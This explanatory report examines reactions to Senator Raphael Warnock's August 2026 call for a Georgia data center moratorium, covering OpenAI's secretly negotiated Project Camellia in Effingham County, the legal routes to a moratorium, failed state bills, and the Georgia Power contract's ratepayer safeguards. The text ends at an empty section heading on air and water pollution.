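# Reactions to Senator Raphael Warnock's August 2026 call for a Georgia data center moratorium

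## What Warnock proposed and what led to it

On 28 August 2026, US Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium on data centers, a temporary halt to their approval or construction. Data centers are buildings or campuses of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. Warnock announced the proposal in Effingham County, near Savannah, where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans one of the largest data center campuses in the country. The proposal would still let developers build if they met five conditions on bills, taxes, secrecy, pollution, and noise and light.

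Senator Warnock's office, in *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, counted 230 data centers already in Georgia and ranked the state sixth in the nation. The Effingham project stood out for its size and for how late nearby residents learned of it.

### Project Camellia

OpenAI calls the campus Project Camellia. It would cover about 1,400 acres near the town of Rincon and draw up to 3.2 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. Warnock's office has compared that to the power supply of 2.3 million homes. Swartz (2026), in *Warnock blasts OpenAI, Effingham for doing data center deal 'in the dark'*, compared it to three of the reactors at Plant Vogtle, Georgia Power's nuclear plant. Swartz also reported that the campus would use more electricity than any other user in the state.

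OpenAI announced the project on 22 July 2026. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) states that Georgia Power will deliver the electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032. The site is in an existing industrial park, the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, on land already zoned for industrial use. The commonly cited cost of $20 billion comes from county leaders, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026), which also puts the number of buildings at four.

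The negotiations had run for about nine months by then, out of public view. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority (IDA), a public body legally separate from the elected county commission, negotiated for the county. The Current, a news outlet on the Georgia coast, reconstructed the talks from interviews and more than 150 pages of records obtained through 12 open-records requests.

Georgia Power was courting data centers to raise its earnings. In October 2025, one of its representatives gave a presentation at the county commissioners' annual retreat on St. Simons Island about how much revenue a data center might bring Effingham. On 30 October, the utility brokered the first meeting between OpenAI and the IDA. OpenAI then negotiated in parallel with the IDA over taxes and investment, with Georgia Power over electricity, and with Broe Real Estate over the land. The deal needed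 all three negotiations to succeed, but county officials could not see what was happening in the talks over electricity and land.

Brandt Herndon, the IDA's chief executive, worked under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) that barred him from revealing details of the project. In early 2026 he was talking to OpenAI by video several times a week, and officials deliberately put little in writing. The school superintendent and other key officials learned of the talks in February, but residents did not. The agreement for the 1,400 acres moved forward in March. At a town hall in Rincon on 21 April, Herndon told residents that the authority was not actively considering a data center project, according to the local newspaper.

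OpenAI released Herndon from the NDA on 13 July. On 21 July the IDA's board unanimously approved a 26-page memorandum of understanding with an OpenAI affiliate. Two people familiar with the planning told The Current that OpenAI had picked the date, two days before the board's routine meeting. The IDA emailed notice to seven people three business days ahead and posted it on its building, but not on its website. State law requires seven days' notice for regular meetings; Herndon says all the board's meetings comply with the law. Three OpenAI delegates attended, but no one from the general public did. The announcement came the next day, and a public open house was held the day after that.

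Under the memorandum, OpenAI must invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five construction phases between 2028 and 2034, which adds up to the county's $20 billion. In exchange, the company receives a tax abatement that lets it pay the equivalent of half the ordinary property tax rate on its buildings and equipment for 15 years. The IDA expects about $870 million from this arrangement.

Some officials who had not signed an NDA also kept quiet about the deal. Roger Burdette, a county commissioner, and others in this group told The Current that they did not want to scare OpenAI away.

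### The visit of 28 August

Warnock, who grew up in coastal Georgia, came to Effingham on a Friday. Georgia Power had signed its supply contract with OpenAI the day before, WSB-TV reported in *After giant Georgia data center approval, Warnock pushes for state moratorium*.

Warnock first viewed the site with John Smith, who lives across the street from it. He then went to Guyton, about 11 miles away, and met privately with a handful of residents in a Lutheran church for about 30 minutes. They included members of the Protect Effingham Alliance, a local group critical of the project. Warnock's office said the residents worried about higher utility costs and more water, light and noise pollution. The photograph in the Effingham Herald's *Warnock Criticizes Lack of Transparency on Effingham Data Center* shows Smith and four other residents, Raymond Carver, Manjusha Prasad, Carrie Weber and Isaiah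 Scott, standing behind Warnock as he speaks to reporters outside the church.

He spoke to them mostly about secrecy. Warnock described an agreement "worked out in the dark, under the cover of night" and objected that nobody had held a public hearing. Eric Johnson, a member of the IDA, had already defended the private talks by saying that misinformation would have led residents to reject any data center. Warnock responded directly to that defense. He said, "This is not OpenAI County, this is Effingham County," and, as The Current reported, called going ahead without hearing from the people who live there "the height of arrogance and hubris."

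In the speech, Warnock also called Congress "feckless" and too slow to regulate AI and the data centers behind it. He argued that without federal rules, states and towns end up in "a race to the bottom," and he proposed the statewide moratorium as a substitute for those rules, which he could not get. He and Jon Ossoff, Georgia's other senator, had asked federal officials for help in earlier months and received no response.

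Warnock did not express opposition to data centers as such. *Warnock calls for Georgia data center moratorium* (Jones, 2026) quotes him asking that those who come "to create jobs and bring new opportunities" also build relationships with the people already there. He also praised the residents for uniting across party lines in a county that often votes Republican.

### The five conditions

The exact terms are in the press release that Senator Warnock's office published that day, *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. A specific project could escape the moratorium only if it met these conditions:

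1. "There are no water or electric bill increases because of the data center." The words "because of" matter, since bills can rise for other reasons and someone would have to work out which part of an increase the data center caused.
2. "There are no sweetheart tax giveaways to developers." The office did not define "sweetheart." It could cover every abatement or only the unusually generous ones.
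3. "There are no NDAs."
4. "The data center will not cause air and water pollution." Read literally this allows none at all, and the office set no threshold.
5. "There is no ambiguity around noise and light pollution." This is looser than the fourth condition. A developer who disclosed precise noise levels might satisfy it and still be noisy.

Swartz and The Current both described Warnock's last point as a demand that developers prevent noise and light pollution, which is stricter than his call to remove ambiguity about it.

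Warnock's proposal would halt data center construction by default but exempt each project whose developer meets all five conditions. A flat ban would allow no exemptions, and an ordinary moratorium ends for all projects at once, on a set date or when a study is finished. Warnock's version is more like a permit standard that applies to each project separately. In principle, it could last for years while construction continued at the sites that qualified.

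It is hard to judge how many sites would qualify, because the conditions concern results, and nobody can observe a data center's effect on electric bills before it runs. In his spoken remarks, Warnock said developers should build only when they "can make guarantees on utility rates, on pollution and transparency." A company can give a guarantee before construction begins, but its worth depends on who enforces it and what happens if the company breaks it, and Warnock addressed neither.

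The release also gives no end date or review date for the moratorium. It does not specify who should impose the moratorium, or which agency, court or official would decide whether a project has met the conditions. It sets no minimum size, so the moratorium would seem to cover a small server building as well as a 3.2 GW campus.

News outlets differed on whether the moratorium would cover projects that officials have already approved, an awkward question given where Warnock was speaking. WSB-TV reported a moratorium "starting with" the Effingham project. Swartz wrote that the rule would apply "going forward" and to "similar projects," which suggests that it might not cover Project Camellia itself. Neither outlet directly quoted Warnock using its phrase, and the release does not settle the question.

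If the moratorium reached Project Camellia, the campus would have trouble with at least one condition and perhaps two. OpenAI had promised in July that the project would not raise residents' electricity rates, which addresses part of the first condition. The project's tax abatement might count as a sweetheart giveaway. Officials had also signed at least one NDA, though Herndon's had lapsed six weeks before Warnock spoke. Only Warnock's office could say whether "there are no NDAs" means that none are in force or that none were ever signed, a condition the project could no longer meet. A ban on NDAs would not have made Burdette and the other officials who had signed nothing speak up.

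Senator Warnock's office corrected the project's name in the release after publishing it. An archived copy from the morning of 29 August has "Camilla" in two places, where the later version has "Camellia." The conditions are identical in both versions. The following week, the office restated the proposal in *Warnock Calls for Data Center Moratorium After Visiting OpenAI Site* as a halt to "all data center construction." That phrase sounds broader, but it still leaves open whether the halt would cover approved projects, how long it would last and who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

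### Who could impose a moratorium

Warnock could not enact the state moratorium he called for on 28 August. As a US senator, he votes on federal law, while Ballotpedia's *Article III, Georgia Constitution* shows that the state's legislative power belongs to the General Assembly, made up of Georgia's own senate and house of representatives. Warnock has no vote there and no authority over state agencies or county commissions. He could propose a federal moratorium in Congress, but for a state one he had to ask others to act.

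The General Assembly is the most obvious of them, and state lawmakers had drafted a way to do it months before Warnock's visit. *House Bill 1012* (Romman, Ridley and colleagues, 2026) would have barred every county, city and local authority from issuing any permit, license or certificate for building a data center until 1 March 2027. Permits issued before 1 July 2026 would have stayed valid. The bill thus specified the length of the halt and its effect on earlier approvals, both of which Warnock later left open. It had no exemption for developers who met conditions. LegiList's *HB 1012* (2026) shows the bill in a House committee, with no action after 28 January. A second bill, *House Bill 1059* (Jackson, Schofield and colleagues, 2026), would have combined a moratorium with a new commission to assess the effects of data centers.

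A statewide law might still face a constitutional objection. Under Article IX of the Georgia Constitution, the governing authority of each county and city "may exercise the power of zoning," and the General Assembly may pass general laws "establishing procedures" for its use. The lawyers' presentation *Legal Foundations of Planning and Zoning* (2011) interprets this to mean that the legislature can set only procedural requirements for zoning. On that reading, the legislature could not stop counties from approving a whole class of building. Romman and colleagues seem to have anticipated this objection. They based their bill on a clause in Article III that allows the legislature to restrict land use to protect natural resources and the environment, and they wrote the bill's findings in the same terms. A court might accept that basis. Both sides have a reasonable argument, and the 2011 presentation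 is a nonbinding summary for practitioners.

The governor's power to stop construction without the legislature is less certain. Article V of the Georgia Constitution gives the governor the chief executive powers and the duty to "take care that the laws are faithfully executed." That duty covers only existing laws, so the governor would need authority under an existing statute.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used such a route six weeks before Warnock spoke. On 14 July 2026 she signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centers. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order pauses discretionary environmental permits from a state agency under her control for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, until another agency completes a study of the industry's effects. The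 pause applies to permit applications that were still incomplete, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Developers need these permits, but the order does not forbid construction outright.

A Georgia governor could try something similar with state permits, but its legality would depend on how much discretion Georgia's permit laws give the agencies, and New York's order is not evidence of that. Counties and cities would also still control zoning. Emergency powers look like a weaker basis, because they are meant for disasters and using them against ordinary construction would be a stretch. The Congressional Research Service (2004) wrote that the Georgia governor's emergency powers included controlling evacuation traffic, making aid agreements with other states and taking charge of civil forces. Still, the Washington Examiner reported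 in June, nearly three months before Warnock's call, that Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee for governor, had proposed to impose a moratorium if elected (*Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia*, 2026).

A Georgia governor can veto legislation, and the General Assembly needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override, according to the state's guide *Governor's Office*. Brian Kemp, the Republican governor when Warnock spoke, was a prominent supporter of data centers, so without an override, a moratorium law would have needed Kemp to change his mind or a new governor to take office.

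Counties and cities have the clearest power to impose a moratorium, and several had used it before 28 August. Savannah's council adopted a 155-day moratorium, which Van Brimmer (2026) described in *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown* as a way to gain time to study the city's zoning laws. Bulloch County's commissioners had voted 6–0 in February for a 90-day freeze on approving data center land use plans. But a local moratorium applies only within the jurisdiction of the government that adopts it. Bulloch's covered only the unincorporated part of the county, as the Statesboro Herald noted, and left out the city of Statesboro, which had not adopted one. Local moratoriums would cover the whole state only if all 159 counties, and the cities that run their own zoning, adopted them.

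## The governor, the legislature and the utility regulator

Governor Brian Kemp rejected Warnock's proposal within four days. Annalise Morning, his deputy press secretary, told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, by email that the governor "does not support a blanket, statewide moratorium on data centers." Kemp would rather let local communities choose whether a data center, or any other development, is right for them. Buis (2026) published the email on 1 September in *Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia*. The email is the clearest answer to Warnock from any state official, although "blanket" poorly describes a proposal that would exempt every project meeting the five conditions.

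Kemp was blunter in person, calling a statewide moratorium "insane" and saying, "It's the locals that are making these decisions," according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom*. Fox 5 presented the remarks as a reply to Warnock but did not say when or where Kemp made them. Kemp had also used the word "insane" in June about someone else, so some of the remarks may predate Warnock's call.

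### Kemp's case for local choice

Kemp made the June remark in an interview with Bloomberg Television on June 3. He attacked the moratorium promised by Bottoms, the Democratic nominee, and warned against "moratoriums on growth." He cited Early County, one of the poorest counties in the United States, where a sawmill had just closed. He said people there asked for his help in getting a data center as soon as he stepped out of the car, because they wanted the jobs and hoped for lower property taxes. The Washington Examiner reported that Kemp also said he was not for pushing data centers into places "where the local governments and the people don't want it." His office repeated his argument against moratoriums nearly three months later, in response to Warnock.

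In 2024 the General Assembly passed a bill to suspend the state's sales tax exemption for data centers for two years, and Kemp vetoed it. According to Albany CEO's *Impact of Data Centers in Georgia 'A Mixed Bag'* (2025), the veto came after the Georgia Chamber and other business groups argued that ending the incentive would discourage investment.

Local choice cannot explain that veto, because suspending the exemption would have made the state's offer to developers less generous without stopping Early County or anywhere else from approving a data center. The exemption will now run until the end of 2031 unless lawmakers change it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). University of Georgia auditors estimated that 70% of the state's data center projects would probably have come without the tax breaks, and projected that the state's lost revenue would reach about $867 million by 2030,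 as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center tax breaks, energy costs emerge as targets for Georgia lawmakers* (2026) reported. Kemp's positions seem most consistent with supporting the industry's growth while promising not to force projects on places that refuse them.

Effingham is a difficult case for that promise because nobody had let the community choose, if "community" means the people who live there. The IDA, not the elected county commissioners, had negotiated the deal, and had done so in secret. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them angry, came to the open house on 23 July, according to The Current GA's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026). The Current GA's *OpenAI data center sparks intense debate at Effingham County meeting* (2026) reported that about 70 people attended a county commission workshop on 29 August, the day after Warnock's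 visit, and that almost all of them opposed the project.

Kemp's side has a good reply, which is that Effingham's elected officials were involved in the decision. County Commissioner Jamie DeLoach said in July that he and his colleagues had asked tough questions about the environment and other issues. He said they had found a project that would use little water and would not raise residents' energy costs, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Voters can remove commissioners who misjudge such a project. A crowd at a meeting is also a poor measure of opinion across a whole county, especially one whose government estimates that the average homeowner's property tax will fall by 40%. Local governments elsewhere have refused or paused data centers, and Senator Warnock's office counted 24 Georgia cities and counties with moratoriums in July. On this view,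 the fault in Effingham was secrecy, and the state could require disclosure without taking the decision away from Early County.

This argument works well against a statewide halt but is less convincing as a defense of Georgia's current rules. The county commission still had to approve the site plan when Warnock visited, and County Manager Tim Callanan expected it to review a preliminary version on 14 September. But that review covers the layout and whether it meets requirements such as buffers and setbacks, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*. Commissioners do not use it to decide whether the county wants a data center, and the land was already zoned for industry. Kemp's office also proposed no disclosure law in its statement.

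### The bills that failed in 2026

State lawmakers had considered several remedies months before Warnock's call and passed none. Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* counted roughly 20 failed data center measures in the 2026 session. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, wrote that after months of debate, lawmakers "did nothing."

Two of the failed bills were the moratorium bills from state House Democrats Ruwa Romman of Duluth and Derrick Jackson of Tyrone. Plural Policy's bill tracker shows no votes on Romman's HB 1012. Jackson's HB 1059 got no further than a procedural second reading on 2 February, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

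Other bills would have addressed individual problems that Warnock later listed, without stopping construction. The main one on electricity costs was Senate Bill 34, from Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican from Rome who chairs the Senate Finance Committee. It would have barred utilities from putting the fuel, generation and transmission costs of data centers into residential rates, according to News From The States' *Outrage over surge of data centers in Georgia* (2026). HB 1063, a softer House bill from Brad Thomas, would have required utilities to write contracts under which data centers pay for the extra infrastructure they need, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation. Either bill would have written into law a protection that now depends on the PSC and on contracts the public cannot read.

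Senate Bill 410 would have ended the sales tax exemption immediately, and Senate Bill 408 would have ended it on 1 January 2027. Senate Bill 436, a milder version of the measure Kemp had vetoed, would have suspended new exemption certificates for a year.

The bill closest to Warnock's complaint about secrecy was Senate Bill 421, the Data Center Transparency Act. Its sponsor, Atlanta Democrat RaShaun Kemp, said it was alarming that cities could sign NDAs that hide how much water and power these projects use. The bill would have required local governments and authorities to publish those figures, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Sen. RaShaun Kemp Introduces Legislation to Address Data Center Transparency* (2026). Warnock's call for "no NDAs" goes much further, since the bill would still have let a local authority keep the company's name and the tax terms confidential. LegiScan's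 *GA SB421* (2026) lists no action after the Senate referred the bill on 27 January.

Any new attempt would have to get past Jon Burns, the Republican Speaker of the House, who assigns bills to committees and calls them for debate. Burns was born and raised in Effingham County, according to the Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *OneGeorgia Authority Governing Board*. The Georgia House of Representatives' *Jon Burns Re-Elected as Georgia's Speaker of the House* states that his district covers part of Effingham, along with Screven County and part of Bulloch. It is unclear whether the OpenAI site in Effingham is in his district.

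Burns had been cautious before the call. In 2025 he set up a special committee on the energy and water demands of data centers and other large users. When asked in January 2026 about withdrawing the tax breaks, he said that many people had made decisions based on them and "that's a discussion we'll have on down the road," according to Route Fifty's *Outrage over surge of data centers in Georgia* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, neither Burns nor any other legislative leader appears to have answered Warnock publicly, and no data center bill appears to have been announced or filed for the 2027 session. The 2026 bills cannot carry over because a new two-year legislature begins in January, so their sponsors would have to file new ones.

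### Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI

In the June interview, Kemp also argued that data centers need not raise household bills, and he gave some of the credit to "a great rate structure" from the PSC. The PSC, which has five elected members, does not approve data centers or choose their sites, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *Chairman Shaw, Commissioner Pridemore Address Data Center Issues in Letter to FERC* (2026). It does oversee the contracts under which Georgia Power supplies them.

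Those contracts follow a rule that the PSC adopted in January 2025 for customers using more than 100 megawatts. Each billing period, these customers pay the ordinary rate or a minimum bill, whichever is higher. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum bill for every period left in the contract. Georgia Power must show each contract to the PSC's staff at least 30 days before signing it, and the staff may object if the terms leave other customers exposed. Even if the staff objects, a contract takes effect without a vote if the commissioners do nothing for 30 days.

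Georgia Power submitted the OpenAI contract on 15 July, a week before the public learned of the project, and the PSC's staff had until 14 August to object. On 13 August Tom Bond, the PSC's director of utilities, told commissioners that his staff would object unless the company agreed to changes. An objection would have been the first under the rule, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center under regulators' microscope* (2026). Peter Hubbard, one of the two Democrats on the commission, had asked the staff to object and wanted the commissioners to take their own position.

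Georgia Power avoided the objection that afternoon by agreeing to treat the contract as if it had arrived on 27 July. That moved the deadline to 26 August, The Current GA (2026) reported. Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, pointed out that this delayed the company by 12 days, whereas a formal objection would have delayed it by 30. The new deadline fell one day before the next scheduled meeting of the PSC's energy committee. Patty Durand, founder of Georgians for Affordable Energy, saw that as a way to sideline the commissioners.

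The staff and Georgia Power agreed on the last day. In a joint letter filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), Georgia Power accepted new safeguards and the staff said it "does not object." Haswell (2026), in *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, confirmed for Georgia Power that the 3,210-megawatt contract was "deemed approved on August 26, 2026." That was two days before Warnock spoke, so the approval was not a response to him. News reports that the PSC approved the contract are right about the legal effect, but no commissioner voted on it.

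Skibell reported a term of 25 years. The length of the term determines how much money Georgia Power can count on. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had asked the PSC in an August letter to insist on at least 20 years. The Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy also signed the letter. NRDC (2026) argued that utilities often pay off plants and power lines over 30 years or more, so a short contract leaves later customers with the remaining debt. A 25-year term would satisfy the request but still leave some of that risk. The protection would be weaker if the 25 years include optional renewals, because the new safeguards cover only a contract's initial term.

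#### The added safeguards

The most important safeguard applies when a data center leaves early. Georgia Power promised that it would not ask customers below 100 megawatts, a group that includes every household, to make up the resulting shortfall. The letter defines the shortfall for all of the utility's data center customers together:

*Shortfall = forecast cost of serving them − their actual and forecast revenue − termination payments − savings from reusing or reselling the capacity − other net benefits*

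Suppose, with invented figures, that serving the data centers is expected to cost $10 billion and one leaves, cutting their total payments to $9 billion. If termination payments and resold capacity bring in $700 million, and there are no other benefits to count, the shortfall is $300 million. Georgia Power could not seek it from households. The commissioners would decide whether anyone else, including other large customers, should pay it.

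The promise has two weaknesses. Its formula uses forecast costs, so if a new power plant costs more than Georgia Power predicted, the overrun does not seem to count as part of the shortfall. The promise also applies only after an early termination. In both situations, commissioners could rely on the PSC's general aim, restated in the letter, that smaller customers should bear none of the costs of serving data centers, but that aim leaves more room for argument than a formula would.

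Georgia Power also raised the "downward pressure" it had agreed to put on the typical residential bill from 2029 through 2031, from $8.50 a month to at least $15. To deliver this, the company will assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers when it files its next base rate case in July 2028. The more revenue it assumes from them, the less it can seek from other customers.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) explains that base rates will be $15 lower than they otherwise would have been, which is not the same as a $15 cut. If storm repairs and fuel add $20 to a monthly bill over the same period, the household still pays $5 more. Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, nevertheless said the typical family could expect to save $180 a year.

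OpenAI separately agreed to let Georgia Power cut its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third of the total, when the grid is under strain. No Georgia Power customer had accepted such a term before. The term could reduce the number of power plants the utility has to build. Hubbard, otherwise a critic of the contract, said every data center contract should include a similar one.

#### What remains secret

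The public cannot see the contract's minimum bill, the collateral OpenAI must provide, the rules for reducing its demand or the price it pays, though PSC commissioners and staff can. Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club told the PSC that he had read all 100 pages in about five seconds because the contract was "redacted in its entirety." Georgia Power's spokesman, Joshua Peacock, said that publishing the terms would hurt the company's ability to compete and eventually hurt ratepayers. At the August hearing, Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal environmental group, responded to that general argument by saying that the location and peak demand were already public, so redacting everything "strains credulity."

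The joint letter loosens this a little by requiring Georgia Power to publish a summary of each new contract and report on its data center customers twice a year. The OpenAI summary was due by 5 September, but as of 5 December 2026 it is unclear whether the company met that deadline or how much it disclosed.

The secrecy also bears on another of Warnock's conditions, "no NDAs." Haswell wrote that an NDA governs the contract's terms, and that NDA was in force when Warnock made his demand a day later, whereas Brandt Herndon's agreement had lapsed in July. Warnock's office has not said whether the condition covers a contract between two companies as well as agreements that bind public officials.

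### Does the contract meet Warnock's condition on bills?

Warnock's first condition is that the data center does not raise water or electric bills. The power contract does not affect water bills. It does much to meet the condition on electric bills, since the PSC's staff, who have read it, concluded that smaller customers are protected from the costs of serving OpenAI. Alicia Johnson, a Democratic commissioner whose district includes Effingham, had pressed for more scrutiny and then supported the agreement for its "meaningful protections," according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). Jason Shaw, the Republican chairman, called the protections some of the strongest in the nation.

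The main doubt concerns how the PSC divides the cost of new power plants. Georgia uses a method called 12 coincident peak, which charges each class of customer according to its share of demand during each month's peak hour. Because the method pools the costs of old and new plants, if households account for half of peak demand, they pay about half the cost of a new plant, even if Georgia Power built it for a data center. NRDC and its partners warned that households could end up paying roughly half the cost of the generation needed for OpenAI. Pooling also means that a data center takes on part of the cost of existing plants. Which effect is larger depends on what the new plants cost and what OpenAI pays. Georgia Power's costs of serving large customers will stay secret until 2028, according to NRDC's *Georgia PSC Vote Keeps Public in the Dark About Energy Rates*.

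Nobody outside the PSC and the two companies could have confirmed on 28 August that the condition was met. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, objected that the joint letter was "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs shift to other customers later. Hubbard compared the agreement to a promissory note that a future commission must choose to enforce, which takes three votes out of five. Two of the five seats, including his own, were on the ballot in November, as The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026) noted. Warnock had asked for guarantees, and the PSC obtained a written one on early departures. The 2028 rate case will test the wider promise, at about the time OpenAI expects to start drawing power.

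These comments were about the contract, and most came before Warnock's call. As of 5 December 2026, no commissioner appears to have replied to him. The closest to a reply is an April letter in which Shaw and fellow commissioner Tricia Pridemore answered similar concerns from Senator Ossoff by listing the PSC's protections for ratepayers. During the contract review, before Warnock came to Effingham, the PSC had already arranged to hold its 15 September meeting in Savannah and take public comments there.

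A moratorium could weaken the promise on bills. The increase from $8.50 to $15 applies only to the extent that the PSC approves enough large contracts, including future ones, to use the new generating capacity it certified in December 2025. Georgia Power had sought about 9,900 megawatts, and OpenAI would take roughly a third of that. If a moratorium kept other data centers from signing contracts, Georgia Power could argue that it no longer owed the full $15, while still having to pay for plants already under way. The joint letter also allows either side to propose changes if a new law materially harms the agreement. Warnock's exemption for projects that meet his conditions would reduce this problem only if enough projects qualified.

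## OpenAI, Georgia Power and business groups

"We support Senator Warnock's focus on protecting Georgia families and local communities," an OpenAI spokesperson said. The statement, as Swartz reported it, did not address the moratorium. The spokesperson said the company had been meeting residents, local organizations and elected officials since it announced Project Camellia. OpenAI also promised to pay for the electric infrastructure and service the campus needs, cool it with a closed-loop system that uses little water, and provide $80 million in community benefits. It had already made all three promises on 22 July, five weeks before Warnock's visit.

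In its reported statement, OpenAI did not use those promises to argue that its project deserved an exemption under Warnock's terms. That argument would have been hard to win, because Warnock also wanted no sweetheart tax deals and no NDAs, and the project came with a large tax abatement and nine months of secret talks. Warnock said the company's approach had been "anything but open."

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief policy officer, had already accepted part of Warnock's premise. In July he told Axios that companies will get approval for data centers only if they are "doing right by these communities." He went further in the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*, saying that the company had to earn both trust and "the right to build this." Neither remark addresses the moratorium Warnock proposed.

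### Which promises bind the company

OpenAI called its July list "initial commitments" that would guide how it develops and operates the campus. Some of its commitments to Effingham are in signed agreements, while others appear only in that list or in the county manager's account of the company's plans. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reported that the memorandum with the IDA covers investment and jobs but not the $80 million.

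| Commitment | Where it appears | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases | Memorandum with the IDA | The IDA |
| Pay for the campus's electric infrastructure and service | July list and the contract with Georgia Power | Georgia Power, under PSC oversight |
| Use closed-loop cooling | July list | Nobody named |
| Provide $80 million in community benefits | July list | Nobody named |
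| Publish an independent audit every year | July list | Nobody named |
| Use batteries for backup power | County manager's account | Nobody named |
| Submit a noise study before construction | County manager's account of a requirement | The county |

The audit could put some pressure on OpenAI even without a penalty, because an independent firm would publish its findings each year. An auditor can easily check whether OpenAI has spent $80 million, but it is harder to check whether water use is "minimal," the word in the July list, unless someone first sets a numerical limit.

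OpenAI said it would write the commitments into a "Georgia Community Compact," with specific terms and "clear accountability measures" based on what residents asked for. If OpenAI signed the Compact as a contract with the county or a residents' group, the other side could sue over a broken promise, whereas merely publishing it would give residents a more detailed list of commitments but no new power. As of 5 December 2026, no signed Compact appears to have been published.

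Who will run the campus is also unsettled, since the July announcement left its financing and "operating model" to be worked out. At a site in Ohio, SB Energy will build, own and operate a data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI chose a similar arrangement in Effingham, its promises on cooling and noise would have little effect unless they also bound the owner. The IDA's memorandum is already with a separate company, an OpenAI affiliate called Octans GA LLC.

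### The promises and the five conditions

#### Electric and water bills

OpenAI's promise on electricity is almost the same as Warnock's demand. In its July list, the company said rates "will not go up for residents because of this project," and Warnock's condition also uses the phrase "because of." The safeguards that the PSC's staff obtained in August give this promise more legal backing than OpenAI's other promises, although the public cannot read the contract.

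OpenAI has made no matching promise about water bills. It has promised to use little water, so the effect on bills will probably be small if the cooling system works as the company describes.

Nearly all the electricity a computer chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to carry outdoors. In traditional data centers, warm water runs through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and takes heat away. The Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers* covers a 26 August session at which Akanksha Menon, a mechanical engineer at Georgia Tech, explained alternatives to evaporation to Effingham residents. She said evaporation can consume roughly 80% of the water in such a system. The operator has to treat or reuse the rest.

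In a closed loop, the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes, picking up heat near the chips and releasing it at a heat exchanger. OpenAI compares this to a car radiator. The liquid never touches the air, so almost none evaporates, and the operator needs water mainly to fill the pipes and top them up. However, cooling the liquid with fans can use more electricity than a cooling tower does. Chillers, which work somewhat like large air conditioners, also use more.

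A data center with closed-loop cooling can still evaporate water, because the sealed loop that cools the chips may pass its heat to a second, evaporative system. OpenAI seemed to rule this out in July when it said the campus's ongoing water needs would be similar to those of an office building with the same number of employees, for restrooms, kitchens, sanitation and maintenance. Evaporative towers for a 3.2 GW campus would use far more than that. But Menon said the final cooling system is an engineering decision for each facility, and the Georgia Tech experts did not have OpenAI's detailed plans.

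Most of Effingham County is under limits on how much water it can pump from the Floridan aquifer, the region's main source, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (2026). The county will keep buying 4 million gallons a day from Savannah until a $500 million system drawing on the Savannah River opens later this decade.

OpenAI's July list gives no figure for the water needed to fill the loop or for daily use. The Current GA reported that Effingham's planner left the water and energy fields blank on the form he filed with the state on 22 July. Forms filed that week for data centers in Troup and Clayton counties did estimate daily water demand. County Manager Tim Callanan said Effingham could complete the answers only after the regional review. The Current GA asked Brandt Herndon, the IDA's chief executive, about water at the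 July open house, and he referred the reporter to OpenAI.

If the comparison with an office building holds, the campus should barely affect anyone's water bill. Menon pointed out that power plants also use water to generate the campus's electricity. They use it elsewhere, though, and the amount depends on the type of plant.

#### Taxes and secrecy

OpenAI has offered nothing that would satisfy Warnock's condition on taxes. It negotiated the abatement in its memorandum with the IDA. In its July announcement, the company called the project "entirely privately funded," which may be true of the construction money but leaves out the tax revenue local governments give up.

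The county's defenders can point to the $870 million that the IDA estimates OpenAI will still pay over 15 years, an average of $58 million a year. Georgia Power, the county's largest taxpayer in 2025, paid $7 million that year. The deal is lucrative for Effingham, but Warnock's condition is about giveaways to developers. If it covers abatements at all, a 50% discount for 15 years would probably not meet it.

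The July list does not mention NDAs either. OpenAI released Herndon from his NDA in July, but the one covering the Georgia Power contract remained. The company also continued to hold some discussions in private. On 19 August, representatives of the county commission, the school district and the city of Rincon spent an hour and a half questioning Brent Mayo, whom OpenAI expects to oversee construction. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Land Sale Could Bring $38.6M in Effingham Tax Relief* reports that Herndon called the meeting "very helpful, very enlightening" and said the organizers kept it below a quorum, the attendance at which a public body can act. A closed meeting is not an NDA, so it would not breach Warnock's condition as his office worded it, though residents would have learned as little from it as from discussions covered by an NDA.

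#### Air and water pollution

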